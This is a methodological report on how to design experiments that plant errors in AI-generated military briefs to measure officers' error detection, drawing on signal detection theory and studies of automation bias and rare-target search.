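The experimenter revises errors that every pilot reader finds and errors that none of them finds. An easy error can be made harder by shrinking the deviation or moving the evidence to another document, and a hard one easier by doing the reverse. An error that everyone finds is still worth keeping if they find it only by checking the source. For example, if every pilot reader found the false grid reference, but only after opening the patrol report, the error is fair and invisible to anyone who doesn't check. In the main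 study, it will separate officers who open the report from those who don't.

A pilot group can easily be too small or too unlike the participants to show how noticeable an error will be to them. One programmer and two clinical psychologists reviewed a software specification for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a study of AI agents. They were not told that the specification contained three planted errors. All three raised concerns about a covert surveillance feature, but only the programmer spotted a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the database. The programmer also partly noticed a logical contradiction. The database flaw's detection rate of one in three reflects the number of programmers in the group at least as much as the flaw itself.

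If none of three reviewers finds an error, the share of similar people who would find it could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If none of 20 finds it, the upper limit is 14 percent.

The pilot results also let the experimenter match different types of error by how noticeable they are. Suppose 95 percent of the pilot group finds the fuel error and 70 percent finds the grid error, while in the main study 65 percent of officers catch the first and 40 percent the second. The 25-point gap in the main study would not show that officers trust AI more on locations than on arithmetic, because the same gap appeared in the pilot group, whose members were looking for errors. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers reported an error in 69 percent of explanations containing a contradiction and 39 percent of those with an omission. A study that planted contradictions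 in one AI tool's briefs and omissions in another's would make the second tool's users look careless.

Researchers sometimes assume that errors are equally noticeable instead of measuring how noticeable they are. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) treats errors on easy and hard tasks as similarly noticeable, while *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes failures on easy tasks as more noticeable. After researchers revise the errors to match, a new group should read them, because similar scores in a small pilot may be due to luck.

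### Reading a miss against the pilot result

If officers in the main study miss an error that the pilot group also missed, researchers can learn little from it about the officers' trust in AI. The officers may have checked the line carefully and still missed the problem, as the pilot readers did. But if the pilot group found the error easily, something about the working conditions in the main study kept the officers from looking or from seeing it.

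A simple model makes the comparison concrete. Let p be the share of the pilot group that finds the error, and let s be the share of officers in the main study who properly check the line. If their checks succeed as often as the pilot group's, and nobody catches the error without checking, the share m who catch it is

m = s × p

and so s = m/p. When 90 percent of the pilot group finds the small fuel error and 27 percent of officers in the main study catch it, about 30 percent of officers did the multiplication. If the pilot figure is only 10 percent and one of 40 officers catches the error, the estimate is useless. One catch in 40 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 13 percent, which means that almost none of the officers checked or that all of them did.

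Both assumptions can fail. The value of s will be too high if an officer rejects 240,000 litres at a glance, and too low if time pressure makes checks sloppier. A log of the documents officers opened gives a second estimate for errors whose evidence is in the file.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, build a similar baseline into their measure of how well an AI's justification helps readers judge its answer. They first record whether a rater judges the bare answer correctly. They then sort the items into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether that first judgment was correct. The score is the accuracy of raters who see the justification, averaged across the four groups with equal weight, so a justification can't score well just because most of the answers were easy to judge. In their test with 19 undergraduates and 40 maths problems,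 accuracy was 84 percent without the justifications and 81 percent with them, so someone who saw only the second figure might have thought the justifications helped.

### Varying salience on purpose

One objection to making planted errors equally noticeable is that the errors officers meet in service range from absurd to nearly undetectable, and that variation may determine how many they miss. An experimenter who plants only errors that 70 percent of a pilot group can find learns nothing about errors that are easier or harder to notice.

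The mix of errors also changes as models improve. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, from small open ones to Grok-4, and found that the most accurate tended to score among the lowest on their measure, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing justifications. Those models are now well behind the best, and the raters were language models. But if the pattern holds for officers, errors copied from last year's tool will be too easy to notice in a test of this year's.

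The objection is right about studies that use a single level of salience. Matching is still necessary when the aim is to compare two tools or two types of error. For predicting what happens in service, the experimenter can vary salience deliberately and report the catch rate at each level. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Caught by pilot group | Caught in main study | Share of old tool's errors | Share of new tool's errors |
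|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

Multiplying each catch rate by the share of errors at that level and adding the results gives an expected catch rate of 62 percent for the old tool and 30 percent for the new one, even though the officers are equally careful in both cases. A headquarters with a different tool can repeat the calculation with its own shares, which it couldn't do if it had only a single average catch rate.

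An experiment can vary how noticeable an error is without adding more errors to each brief. Nahar and colleagues wrote an accurate, a slightly false and a very false answer to each of 54 questions, then rotated the versions so that each participant saw 18 different questions, six in each version. A military experimenter could likewise give different officers fuel totals that are 8, 50 or 900 percent too large.

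Researchers can analyze the results by fitting a logistic curve that relates the chance of detecting an error to how noticeable it is. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* uses the same kind of curve with data from 60 people whose decision aid dropped in reliability by 0, 5 or 10 percent without warning. It fits the curve to the chance that they had reported a change after 20 to 100 trials. That experiment varied how often the aid was wrong, not how noticeable each error was.

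The hardest part is finding the shares in the last two columns. Experts miss some subtle errors, so their audits overstate the share of obvious errors and make the predicted catch rate too high.

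## How many outputs to make wrong

An experimenter needs many errors to measure how often officers catch them, but officers who keep seeing errors learn to expect more. At the 3 percent error rate of the best tool in the third DASH experiment, 40 officers reviewing 20 plans each would see only about 24 bad plans in total. Making half of the plans bad would give the experimenter 400 to score, but any attentive officer would soon realise that the tool was unusually poor.

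The error rate also depends on what the experimenter counts. A 50-line brief with one false line has an error rate of 2 percent if the experimenter counts lines and 100 percent if the experimenter counts briefs. The relevant rate is the share of false statements if officers check line by line, and the share of bad plans if they accept or reject whole plans. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found several wrong moves in a typical AI-written brief, so planting four errors in a long brief may be realistic. Falsifying every second fuel calculation would not be.

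### The best threshold for flagging

When errors are rare, an officer should demand stronger evidence before flagging a statement. The full rule from signal detection theory is

β* = [P(correct) / P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

Here β* is the likelihood ratio at which an ideal observer starts to flag statements. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the statement were wrong than if it were correct. P(correct) and P(error) are the shares of correct and wrong statements. V_H is the value of a hit, V_CR the value of a correct rejection (leaving a correct statement alone), C_M the cost of a miss, and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. All four values and costs are positive.

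The rule follows from comparing what an officer gains and loses by flagging. Flagging a wrong statement gains V_H and avoids C_M, while flagging a correct one forfeits V_CR and incurs C_FA. Flagging therefore has the higher expected value when the probability that the statement is wrong, times (V_H + C_M), exceeds the probability that it is correct, times (V_CR + C_FA). By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a statement is wrong are P(error)/P(correct) times the likelihood ratio, so solving the inequality for the likelihood ratio gives β*.

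To turn β* into a catch rate, the experimenter needs the officer's sensitivity, d′, which measures how well the officer tells wrong statements from correct ones. With two equally wide bell curves, the best cut-off is

c* = ln β* / d′

and the ideal observer catches a share Φ(d′/2 − c*) of the errors, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, an experiment with monkeys, uses equivalent formulas for β* and c*.

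For example, an officer might have a d′ of 1.5 and equal stakes, so that the second bracket equals 1. If half of the statements are wrong, β* is 1 and c* is 0, and the officer catches Φ(0.75), or 77 percent of the errors. If 5 percent are wrong, β* is 19 and c* is 1.96, and the officer catches Φ(−1.21), or 11 percent, with the same ability. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the second bracket falls to one tenth, β* falls to 1.9, and the catch rate at the 5 percent error rate rises to 63 percent.

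| Share of statements that are wrong | Errors caught, equal stakes | Correct statements flagged, equal stakes | Errors caught, miss ten times as costly | Correct statements flagged, miss ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% | 99% | 78% |
| 20% | 43% | 5% | 91% | 44% |
| 5% | 11% | 0.3% | 63% | 12% |
| 1% | 1% | under 0.01% | 22% | 1% |

Catch rates from studies with different error rates or stakes are not comparable, because the best threshold for flagging a line depends on both. Two studies that report catch rates of 77 and 11 percent could have tested equally able officers who all set their thresholds perfectly. A high catch rate also brings more false alarms. In a 100-line brief with five errors, the officer who catches 63 percent of them flags about 14 lines, of which only three are wrong.

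The values in the formula are the officer's own, and an experimenter can't infer them from the scenario. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that the same objective payoff is worth different amounts to different people, and to one person in different settings. An officer who misses a tank company in a classroom suffers some embarrassment, but the same mistake in service could kill people. A study with many errors and low stakes therefore differs from service conditions in two ways that push the catch rate in opposite directions, and the experimenter can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

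### What people do when errors are rare

The best evidence on how people respond to rare targets comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Standard laboratory searches contain a target about half the time, while breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 percent.

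*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (Hedges' g = −1.80, a very large effect), but their sensitivity did not change consistently. The increase in required evidence was larger when the two rates were further apart, and it was about as large in radiologists and security officers as in novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger increases, so the average may be somewhat inflated. Most of the rare-target conditions had rates of 2 to 5 percent, so there is little evidence about rates between 10 and 30 percent.

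Rare targets can also make people search less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. An officer who has found nothing wrong in a dozen briefs may similarly open fewer source documents.

People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches in which game players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time in 92 percent of cases, but found the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time in only 27 percent. If an experimenter plants nine numerical errors and one invented doctrine paragraph,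 officers may miss the paragraph partly because it is the only error of its kind.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect holds for experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12 percent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

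The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the error rate wasn't the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed they were doing normal clinical work.

The radiologists' false alarms allow a comparison with the ideal observer. They wrongly flagged 20 percent of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory. The pooled rates give a d′ of 1.37 and a c of 0.16 in the clinic, against 1.79 and −0.28 in the laboratory. If the stakes had been the same in both places, an ideal observer with the radiologists' d′ would have caught only about 1 percent of the cancers in the clinic, whereas the radiologists caught 70 percent.

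Higher stakes could account for this. The clinical threshold would be ideal for someone who considers a miss about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, and the laboratory threshold for someone who considers it less than twice as bad. Or people may adjust their thresholds less than they should. Lynn and colleagues describe evidence that people overweight very small stated probabilities, which would have the same effect. Because an experimenter seldom knows which explanation applies, the formula can show why two hit rates are not comparable but can't convert one into the other.

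Rarity can also make people more willing to flag outputs. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time along a continuous scale. As one category became rarer, and nobody told them whether they were right, they widened it to include borderline items. Whether an AI's summary overstates an intelligence report is also a matter of degree, so if clear overstatements are rare, an officer may start flagging mild ones. This is less likely with location errors, because a grid reference is either right or wrong.

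### Constant and varying reliability

The threshold formula assumes that a person examines every statement, which a busy person may not do. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated flight task while automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the participants had to catch the ones the automation missed.

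For some participants the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 percent) in every block, and for others it always caught nine (56.25 percent). For the rest it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. By the fifth block, people with the alternating automation were catching over 80 percent of the faults it missed, while people with constant automation continued to catch few of them. The difference was statistically significant in all 12 blocks except the first.

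The two constant levels produced no significant difference, although one left seven faults per block and the other only two. The threshold formula predicts that people would catch a larger share when failures were more common. With 24 people across four schedules, Parasuraman and colleagues could have missed a modest difference. Their explanation is that people with constant automation decided early on how good it was and then stopped watching closely. When the automation failed completely for the last 20 minutes, these people improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

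How an experimenter distributes errors can therefore matter as much as the total. If every brief contains exactly one error, an officer who notices the pattern can stop reading after finding it. Spreading ten errors irregularly over ten briefs, with none in some and three in others, would avoid that. An irregular spread may also make officers more vigilant, so an experimenter who knows how much the real tool's performance varies between briefs should match that variation. The size of the effect in staff work is uncertain, because participants in the gauge study had two other tasks to do by hand and the automation failed by omitting warnings, not by making false statements.

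### How people learn the error rate

A high error rate can change people's behaviour only if they notice it. The experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* made the rate plain to its 577 participants by showing each of them an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five. The failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

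Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. For each task the researchers drew a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if their bid was at least that high. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what using the tool is worth to them. Bids averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

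Participants bid less when the tool made more errors, but only by 6 cents. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of 20 cents. Part of the gap may be due to caution about losing money or to doubts about writing a good prompt, since success also depended on the participant's instructions. The bids measure willingness to use a tool, so they can't be used to tell whether people who bid less are better at catching its errors.

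Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people have to work out for themselves how often an AI is wrong. Students answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

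When the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95 percent adopted the chatbot's final answer if it had always been right, 80 percent if it had been right half the time and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. In a second experiment without that feedback, the figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent. These students rated the always-right chatbot as wrong less often than the other two, but this did not affect whether they followed it.

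The students had been unsure about those final questions. In a third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues used questions that the students had answered correctly and confidently, and had the chatbot argue for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67 percent gave in to a chatbot that had always been right and 21 percent to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These three experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. A fourth used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, and a good record again made the chatbot more persuasive.

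The search studies support this. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted people's thresholds more when they received feedback after every trial. Staff officers seldom get such prompt feedback, so telling them their score after each brief may make the error rate influence them more than it would in service.

An officer with a scenario file can also get feedback by checking the brief against it, which the students could not do because the researchers had forbidden outside sources. Only the errors the officer catches are evidence that the tool is unreliable, because the rest pass for correct statements. Ten errors that few officers notice may therefore arouse less suspicion than three that everyone notices, so the number an experimenter can safely plant depends on how noticeable the errors are.

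Noticing one error can affect whether a person catches the next. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure. When a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they resolved 1 of 11. These samples are small, but experimenters probably shouldn't treat several errors shown to the same officer as independent tests.

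Practice material can also distort the results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare ones. It also increased false alarms. A practice brief full of errors, followed by a discussion of the answers, could have the same effect on officers. If practice is necessary, the practice brief should have about the same error rate as the main study.

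### Getting enough data at a realistic rate

One remedy is to keep the rate low and run the experiment for a long time. Evans and colleagues could do this because the clinic's routine work supplied thousands of ordinary cases. Each radiologist saw only about eight inserted cases, so the researchers had to treat the whole practice as one observer. A headquarters on a long exercise could supply briefs in the same way, though someone would have to check every brief to find out which statements were correct.

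Planted errors are harder to make safe in a headquarters than in a clinic. The researchers inserted old mammograms from real patients with known diagnoses, gave them fictitious names and blocked them from official interpretation, so a miss could not affect anyone's care. In a headquarters, if an officer misses a false grid reference, other staff may build plans on it. The experimenter needs a way to withdraw the error before it spreads, which rules out inserting errors into live operations. In a classroom, long sessions tire the officers and take a lot of work to prepare, because the experimenter has to write and check every brief.

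A second remedy is to recruit many officers and give each of them a single error. No officer can learn from an earlier planted error, and one false line in a 50-line brief is an error rate of 2 percent, counted by statement. The 49 correct lines still show how readily each officer flags lines. But each officer contributes only one hit or miss, so if half of the officers catch the error, the experimenter can't tell whether half of them check everything or all of them check half of the lines. The design also needs more officers than most units can spare.

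Instead of choosing one rate, the experimenter can assign officers at random to several. To compare the groups fairly, the experimenter scores the same errors in all of them, as Evans and colleagues did by using the same cancers in both settings. With a 60-line brief, the groups could look like this:

| Group | Scored errors, the same for everyone | Additional errors | Error rate by statement |
|---|---|---|---|
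| Low | 2 | 0 | 3% |
| Middle | 2 | 4 | 10% |
| High | 2 | 16 | 30% |

If officers catch the two scored errors 30 percent of the time in the low group and 60 percent in the high group, the difference is due to the extra errors. A headquarters whose tool gets 5 percent of statements wrong can then estimate its own catch rate from the low and middle groups. Estimating the catch rate for a tool with a 0.5 percent error rate would be much riskier, because no group had an error rate near that. Dividing the officers into three groups also makes each group's result less precise.

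One error per officer is usually the best choice for a study that has to predict how a staff will perform with a particular tool, if enough officers are available. Testing several error rates is more useful when the tool's real error rate is unknown or likely to change with the next model. Long sessions make sense mainly when an exercise is producing the briefs anyway.

Stating the error rate beside every result is easy and worth doing with any of these designs. A useful statement would be: "Officers flagged 63 percent of the false statements and 12 percent of the correct ones; 5 percent of statements were false, and officers received no feedback." A reader can calculate a d′ of about 1.5 from the first two figures, and d′ is a better basis than the hit rate for comparison with other studies. It is still imperfect, because officers who stop checking some of the lines will miss the errors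 there however able they are, which lowers their d′ too.

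## The first error after a run of correct outputs

Two studies with the same error rate can produce different catch rates if they place the errors differently. An officer who has read twenty correct briefs before seeing a false grid reference may handle it worse than an officer who caught another error the day before. Researchers call this the first-failure effect, where the "first failure" is the first error a person sees after a run of correct outputs.

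The term covers two claims. One is that people handle the first error worse than they would handle the same error later. To test this, an experimenter gives the same error to people who have seen the aid fail and to people who haven't. The other claim is that the first error makes people trust the aid less and check it more from then on. Testing this requires measuring trust or checking before and after the error. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, officers may do better on a second error only because they have had more practice at the task, with no change in their trust.

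In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens likens an aid's first failure to a black swan, a very rare event that people don't expect to happen to them. An aid might fail 0.1 percent of the time across all its users, yet a typical user would never see it fail.

### Experiments with a life-support simulator

The most informative experiments use a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a fault such as a leaking valve occurs, an alarm goes off and an automated aid gives a diagnosis. The participant can check it by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. The participant also has two smaller tasks to keep up with. If the participant orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays on.

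*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments with this simulator. The first had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. Three groups used different versions of the aid, and the fourth diagnosed every fault by hand. The researchers warned the aided groups that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly over two hours, then got the next one wrong. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43 percent) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 people without an aid got that fault wrong, so it was not especially hard to diagnose.

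Nobody in that experiment met a second wrong diagnosis, so it can't show whether the first has a different effect from later ones. The second experiment can, because half of its 88 students met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. All 88 met one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final error | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
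|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20 percent of the people who had never seen the aid fail accepted the final error, against 5 percent of those who had (p < .03). The groups had practised for about the same time when they met it, so practice is an unlikely explanation. But only 11 people accepted the error, which leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had reported the same 88 people in 2010, so the two papers count as one experiment.)

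The second experiment also supports the claim that a failure changes people. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, trust ratings fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The change in checking lasted longer. Over the two hours, people who had seen the early failure opened 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. That gap did not close as trust recovered, so a researcher who relied on the ratings would have concluded too early that the effect of the failure had worn off.

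Any of these students who accepted the false diagnosis at the start soon found out, because the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair order. An officer who accepts a false grid reference in a brief usually doesn't find out, so the error does not lower that officer's trust in the tool.

### Why people accept the first error

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways people come to accept a wrong diagnosis from an aid. They may skip some of the evidence. They may see that the evidence contradicts the aid but follow it anyway, which the researchers call discounting. Or they may look at the evidence without taking it in.

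The simulator's log of mouse clicks shows who skipped evidence. In the first experiment, 7 of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary reading, while the other 11 had opened all of them. In the second experiment, 6 of the 11 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped one.

To find out what had happened with the other five, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked participants what the readings showed. Four of the five could not report the readings correctly. The fifth knew that they contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 people who had caught the error, only four failed to recall everything they had checked.

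Three of the four people with faulty recall remembered a low nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. They may never have taken in the figure, or they may have read it correctly and then misremembered it to match the diagnosis. Timings from the first experiment point to inattention. People who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, but people who accepted it did not.

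A study that logs which documents officers open would wrongly count an officer who glanced at the patrol report and missed the grid as having checked it. An experimenter can also record how long each document stayed open and, after the decision, ask the officer what the report said. These questions reveal what the study is about, so the experimenter has to ask them only after the officer has encountered the last error.

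Manzey and colleagues also propose that people get into this state because each correct output raises their trust, and they check less as their trust grows. In their account, checking less becomes a habit because the aid is usually right and no harm is visible. Discovering a failure lowers trust by more than a correct output raises it.

Their own data support only part of this claim. Trust rose over a run of correct diagnoses, but in the first experiment people kept opening about 93 percent of the necessary readings throughout, and cut back only on those that were useful but not essential. In the second experiment, people who had seen 20 correct diagnoses accepted the error no more often than people who had seen 5. Whether people had ever seen the aid fail mattered more than how long it had been working correctly.

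### Wrong advice and missing advice

The false location in the brief and the false diagnosis of the valve both give the person something to check. An aid can also fail by leaving out a warning, which can lead the person to miss a problem (an error of omission) rather than act on false information (an error of commission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links both kinds of error to automation bias in settings such as aviation.

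Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded, on a life-support simulator with a diagnostic aid. During training, the aid failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults in one group, and the experimenter told these students afterwards which faults they had missed. The other group heard that the aid could fail but never saw it happen. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

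| Failure in the test | Failed to catch it: only told about failures | Failed to catch it: saw missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| False diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were small, but the top row is still strong evidence for a first-failure effect because both groups faced the same fault at the same point in the test. The second row is less clear because the thirteenth fault may have been easier to notice than the tenth.

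The result for the false diagnosis matters most for the order of planted errors. By then every student had met at least two missed alarms, yet about three quarters accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the group with experience of failures did no better. Seeing the aid miss alarms had taught people to watch for faults it missed, but not to doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs with the reverse result, in which students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more while the aid was silent. They also note that Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another, so people may not separate trust in alarms from trust in diagnoses with every aid.

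The experiment can't show whether wrong advice is harder to catch than missing advice, because the false diagnosis always came last, after more than an hour of work, and required a different kind of check. The experiment does suggest that an officer can face another first failure when a new kind of error appears. An officer who has caught two false grid references may check every grid afterwards and still not notice that the brief leaves out a minefield.

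Readers may also miss an omission in a written brief because they fill it in themselves. Park and colleagues, whose readers caught contradictions in an AI's reasoning far more often than missing steps, suggest that this sometimes happens. An officer who knows that the engineers will sweep the approach to a crossing might similarly fail to notice that the brief never mentions the sweep. Unlike someone relying on an alarm that doesn't sound, the officer has a text to read and a reason to read it critically.

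### Results that do not fit

The size of the effect varies widely, even between experiments that used the same simulator. The share of participants who accepted a first false diagnosis was 20 percent in one, 43 percent in another and about 74 percent in the third. All the participants were engineering students with hours of training. None of these figures can serve as an estimate for staff officers.

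Other studies found no change after a failure. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) describes experiments by Riley in which undergraduates could hand over a simple sorting task to automation that was right either 50 or 90 percent of the time. The share of people using it did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the failure. These results count against the idea that a first failure reliably drives people away from an aid. They are weaker evidence about checking, because people can keep using an aid while watching it more closely.

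In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people worked with a robot that failed more than once. Their trust after a failure depended strongly on their trust before it, but not on the number of earlier failures (p = .72). Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, found that trust fell less after a second failure than after a first. Both results are based on trust ratings, so neither shows whether people handle the first failure worse than later ones.

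It may also matter what people expect. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, had pilots steer around another aircraft with a display that predicted both flight paths and was sometimes wrong. The errors did some harm, especially in complicated encounters. But the pilots knew how unreliable the display was, and they divided their attention between its predictions and the actual positions fairly well. If people know roughly how often an aid fails, the first failure may surprise them less. A general warning is evidently weaker, since the students in the life-support experiments had one and many accepted the error anyway. (The next section deals with what to tell participants.)

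### How long the correct run should be

People can accept an error after only five correct outputs. Six of the 22 students with a run of that length did so, twice as many as after a run of 20, though the difference could easily be due to chance. These six and the other students in their group had also used the aid in a short practice session, where it was always right, so their run was somewhat longer than five.

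Two older studies suggest that time also matters. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had one group do three flight tasks at once, one of which was to watch an automated engine-monitoring system that failed once in a 30-minute session. More people in this group noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. A group that only monitored the engines noticed it equally well in both periods. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) similarly found that people with several tasks became worse at detecting the failures of automation of constant reliability after about 20 minutes, while those who only monitored stayed efficient.

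Growing trust in the automation may not be the cause. Molloy and Parasuraman saw the same decline in a third group doing a simple visual vigilance task, so ordinary lapses of attention may explain part of it. Participants in both studies also had to notice a failure without a prompt, whereas the alarm in the life-support simulator prompted people to check a diagnosis. The length of the run may therefore matter more for missing advice than for wrong advice, although no experiment here compares the two.

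For a study of false statements in briefs, a reasonable minimum is five correct briefs and 20 minutes of work, with other staff duties going on at the same time. A longer run makes sense if the real tool is reliable enough to produce one. If a share e of outputs is wrong and errors occur independently, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is

(1 − e)ⁿ

and the average number of correct outputs before the first error is (1 − e)/e. A planning tool that gets 3 percent of its plans wrong produces 32 good plans on average before a bad one, and has a 54 percent chance of getting through 20 without an error. A run of 20 is realistic for that tool. A tool that gets 2 percent of statements wrong produces a flawless 50-line brief only 36 percent of the time, and five in a row less than 1 percent of the time. An officer who uses it attentively will discover an error in the first few briefs, so a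 long clean run would tell a headquarters little about how its staff will perform after the first week.

The run must also be free of unplanned errors. If the AI makes a mistake of its own in the third brief and an officer finds it, the planted error in the eighth brief is the second failure that officer has seen. The experimenter should therefore check the opening briefs most thoroughly and record every flag an officer raises on them.

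Officers also need a way to learn that the early briefs are right. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot's good record made students more likely to follow it, but only when the students learned the correct answers. The experimenter can give officers a scenario file to check against, or tell them after each brief how the situation turned out. Without either, a run of correct outputs may have no more effect than a run of wrong ones.

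If the first error always comes in the last brief, participants may guess that something is about to happen. Manzey and colleagues told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks, although half did only one and the rest did four. An experimenter can also vary the error's position, for example between the sixth and tenth brief, so that officers who talk to each other can't pass on where to look.

### One observation per officer

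An officer can be surprised by a tool's first error only once. If 40 officers each review ten planted errors, the study yields 400 responses to errors but only 40 to a first failure. No amount of extra material raises that number. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had 14 people per version of the aid, and the numbers who accepted the error were 5, 6 and 7, so it had little chance of showing whether one version was riskier than another. (The worked design later in the report gives the sample sizes needed.)

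A single error is also too few to estimate d′ for an individual officer. The experimenter can estimate it only for the group, taking the false-alarm rate from officers who read the version without the error. Blanchard and colleagues list a study that mixed false chatbot answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz and measured sensitivity and response bias. That design collects more data from each participant, but most of the data come from people who may already have noticed the chatbot making an error.

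Officers who miss the first planted error have not yet discovered a failure, so the second planted error is in a sense their first. Adding their responses to the second error to the first-failure data would be a mistake. Officers who have missed one error are probably less careful than average, and counting them twice would make the whole group look worse. It is safer to count only the first planted error for everyone, and to report the second separately for those who caught the first and those who didn't.

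### Rotating the types of error

If every officer meets the errors in the same order, the experimenter can't separate the effect of being first from the effect of being hard to notice. Suppose that the true catch rates for three planted errors are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Planted error | Caught when it comes first | Caught when it comes later |
|---|---|---|
| False fuel total | 50% | 70% |
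| False grid reference | 30% | 50% |
| Invented doctrine paragraph | 20% | 40% |

Suppose participants catch a doctrine error 40 percent of the time, a grid error 50 percent and a fuel total error 70 percent, but each rate is 20 points lower when the error comes first. An experimenter who always plants the errors in that order records 20, 50 and 70 percent and reports a very large first-failure effect. In the reverse order, the rates are 50, 50 and 40 percent, and there seems to be no effect.

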